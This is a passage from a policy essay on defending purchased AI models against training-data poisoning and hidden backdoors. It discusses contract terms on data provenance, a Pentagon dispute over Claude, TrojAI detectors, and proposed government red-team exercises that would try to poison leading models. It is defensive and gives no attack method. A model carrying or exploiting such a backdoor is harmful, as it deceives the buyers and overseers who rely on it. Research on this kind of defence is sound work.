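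The case touched on the technical question when Lin remarked that the Pentagon had not explained why its own tests would fail to reveal hidden biases in a new model. A good answer is that ordinary tests can easily miss a trigger, but that applies just as much to the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI that the Pentagon was adopting in Claude's place.

### What a contract can add

Contract negotiations over AI have mostly concerned rights of use. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the Pentagon's August 2025 guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI systems. Such rights can also matter for integrity, because a ministry may need permission to scan a model's files or train the model further. But a ministry can hold these rights without knowing who supplied the training data.

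A buyer could ask for terms that do deal with the data's origin:

- The developer keeps records of its data sources, and of the contractors who supplied ratings and example answers, for as long as the buyer uses the model.
- It tells the buyer within a few days if it learns that one of those sources or contractors was compromised, as it might after a breach like the one at Mercor.
- It requires its own suppliers to do the same.
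- It delivers a fixed, signed version of the model and gives notice before replacing it.
- It lets an independent inspector examine the records and run tests that need access to the model's files.

The terms above are much more useful than a promise that all the data is clean, because the developer can keep them and the buyer can check whether it has. No developer could honestly promise clean data, so the only ones to sign would be dishonest. Compensation for a broken promise might satisfy a bank that had lost money, but it would be little use to a ministry after a mistaken military strike.

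Small customers usually have to accept a developer's standard terms, but large ones have more bargaining power. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" in every AI contract and was willing to lose a leading supplier over it, so it could presumably insist on records of training data too. EU banks also get some help from the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires their contracts for technology services that support critical functions to include inspection rights and an exit plan. A bank could use those rights to ask about training data, although the act was not written for that purpose.

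The plan for leaving matters because a buyer may be unable to repair a compromised model and have to replace it. In September, six months after the order to remove Claude, Michael said the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off the model. A buyer that learned of an active backdoor would want to move much faster, and could do so only if it had already tested another model for the same work.

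### Finding out what attackers can do

Contracts and assurance cases depend on evidence, and Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies won't produce enough of it for commercial reasons alone. They point out that the think tank RAND has published a framework for protecting models against theft, but that nobody has defined comparable security levels for tampering. They recommend four steps for the US government in their summary for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank.

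One proposal is for NIST to write voluntary security frameworks that cover the whole life of an AI system. Buyers could then refer to a common standard instead of inventing their own terms. A voluntary framework would have little effect on a developer whose customers never asked about it, so it would work best if large buyers required it in their contracts.

Banerjee and Aarne also want the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where developers and security agencies share information about attacks. This would make a developer's promise to report known problems more valuable, because the developer would know about more of them. If one company found a poisoned set of web pages, the others could search their own data for it. Companies might hesitate to report an attack that could cost them customers, and intelligence agencies might not want to reveal how they learned of one.

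Their research proposal would have agencies such as DARPA and IARPA hire three programme managers to work on detecting compromised models, securing the infrastructure behind them, and controlling models in use. IARPA has already run a programme called TrojAI, whose detectors did best on small models with fixed triggers, so a new programme would need to test much larger models and subtler triggers.

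The most useful recommendation for buyers is probably government-led attack exercises, in which teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' systems and private security companies would try to poison leading models. These exercises could show whether a harmful backdoor can get through a commercial developer's filters and survive its full post-training, which no published experiment has done. The developer would have to cooperate and make sure that no poisoned model reached its customers. If skilled attackers failed after several serious attempts, buyers would have better evidence than any certificate now offers, though only for the kinds of attack that were tried.
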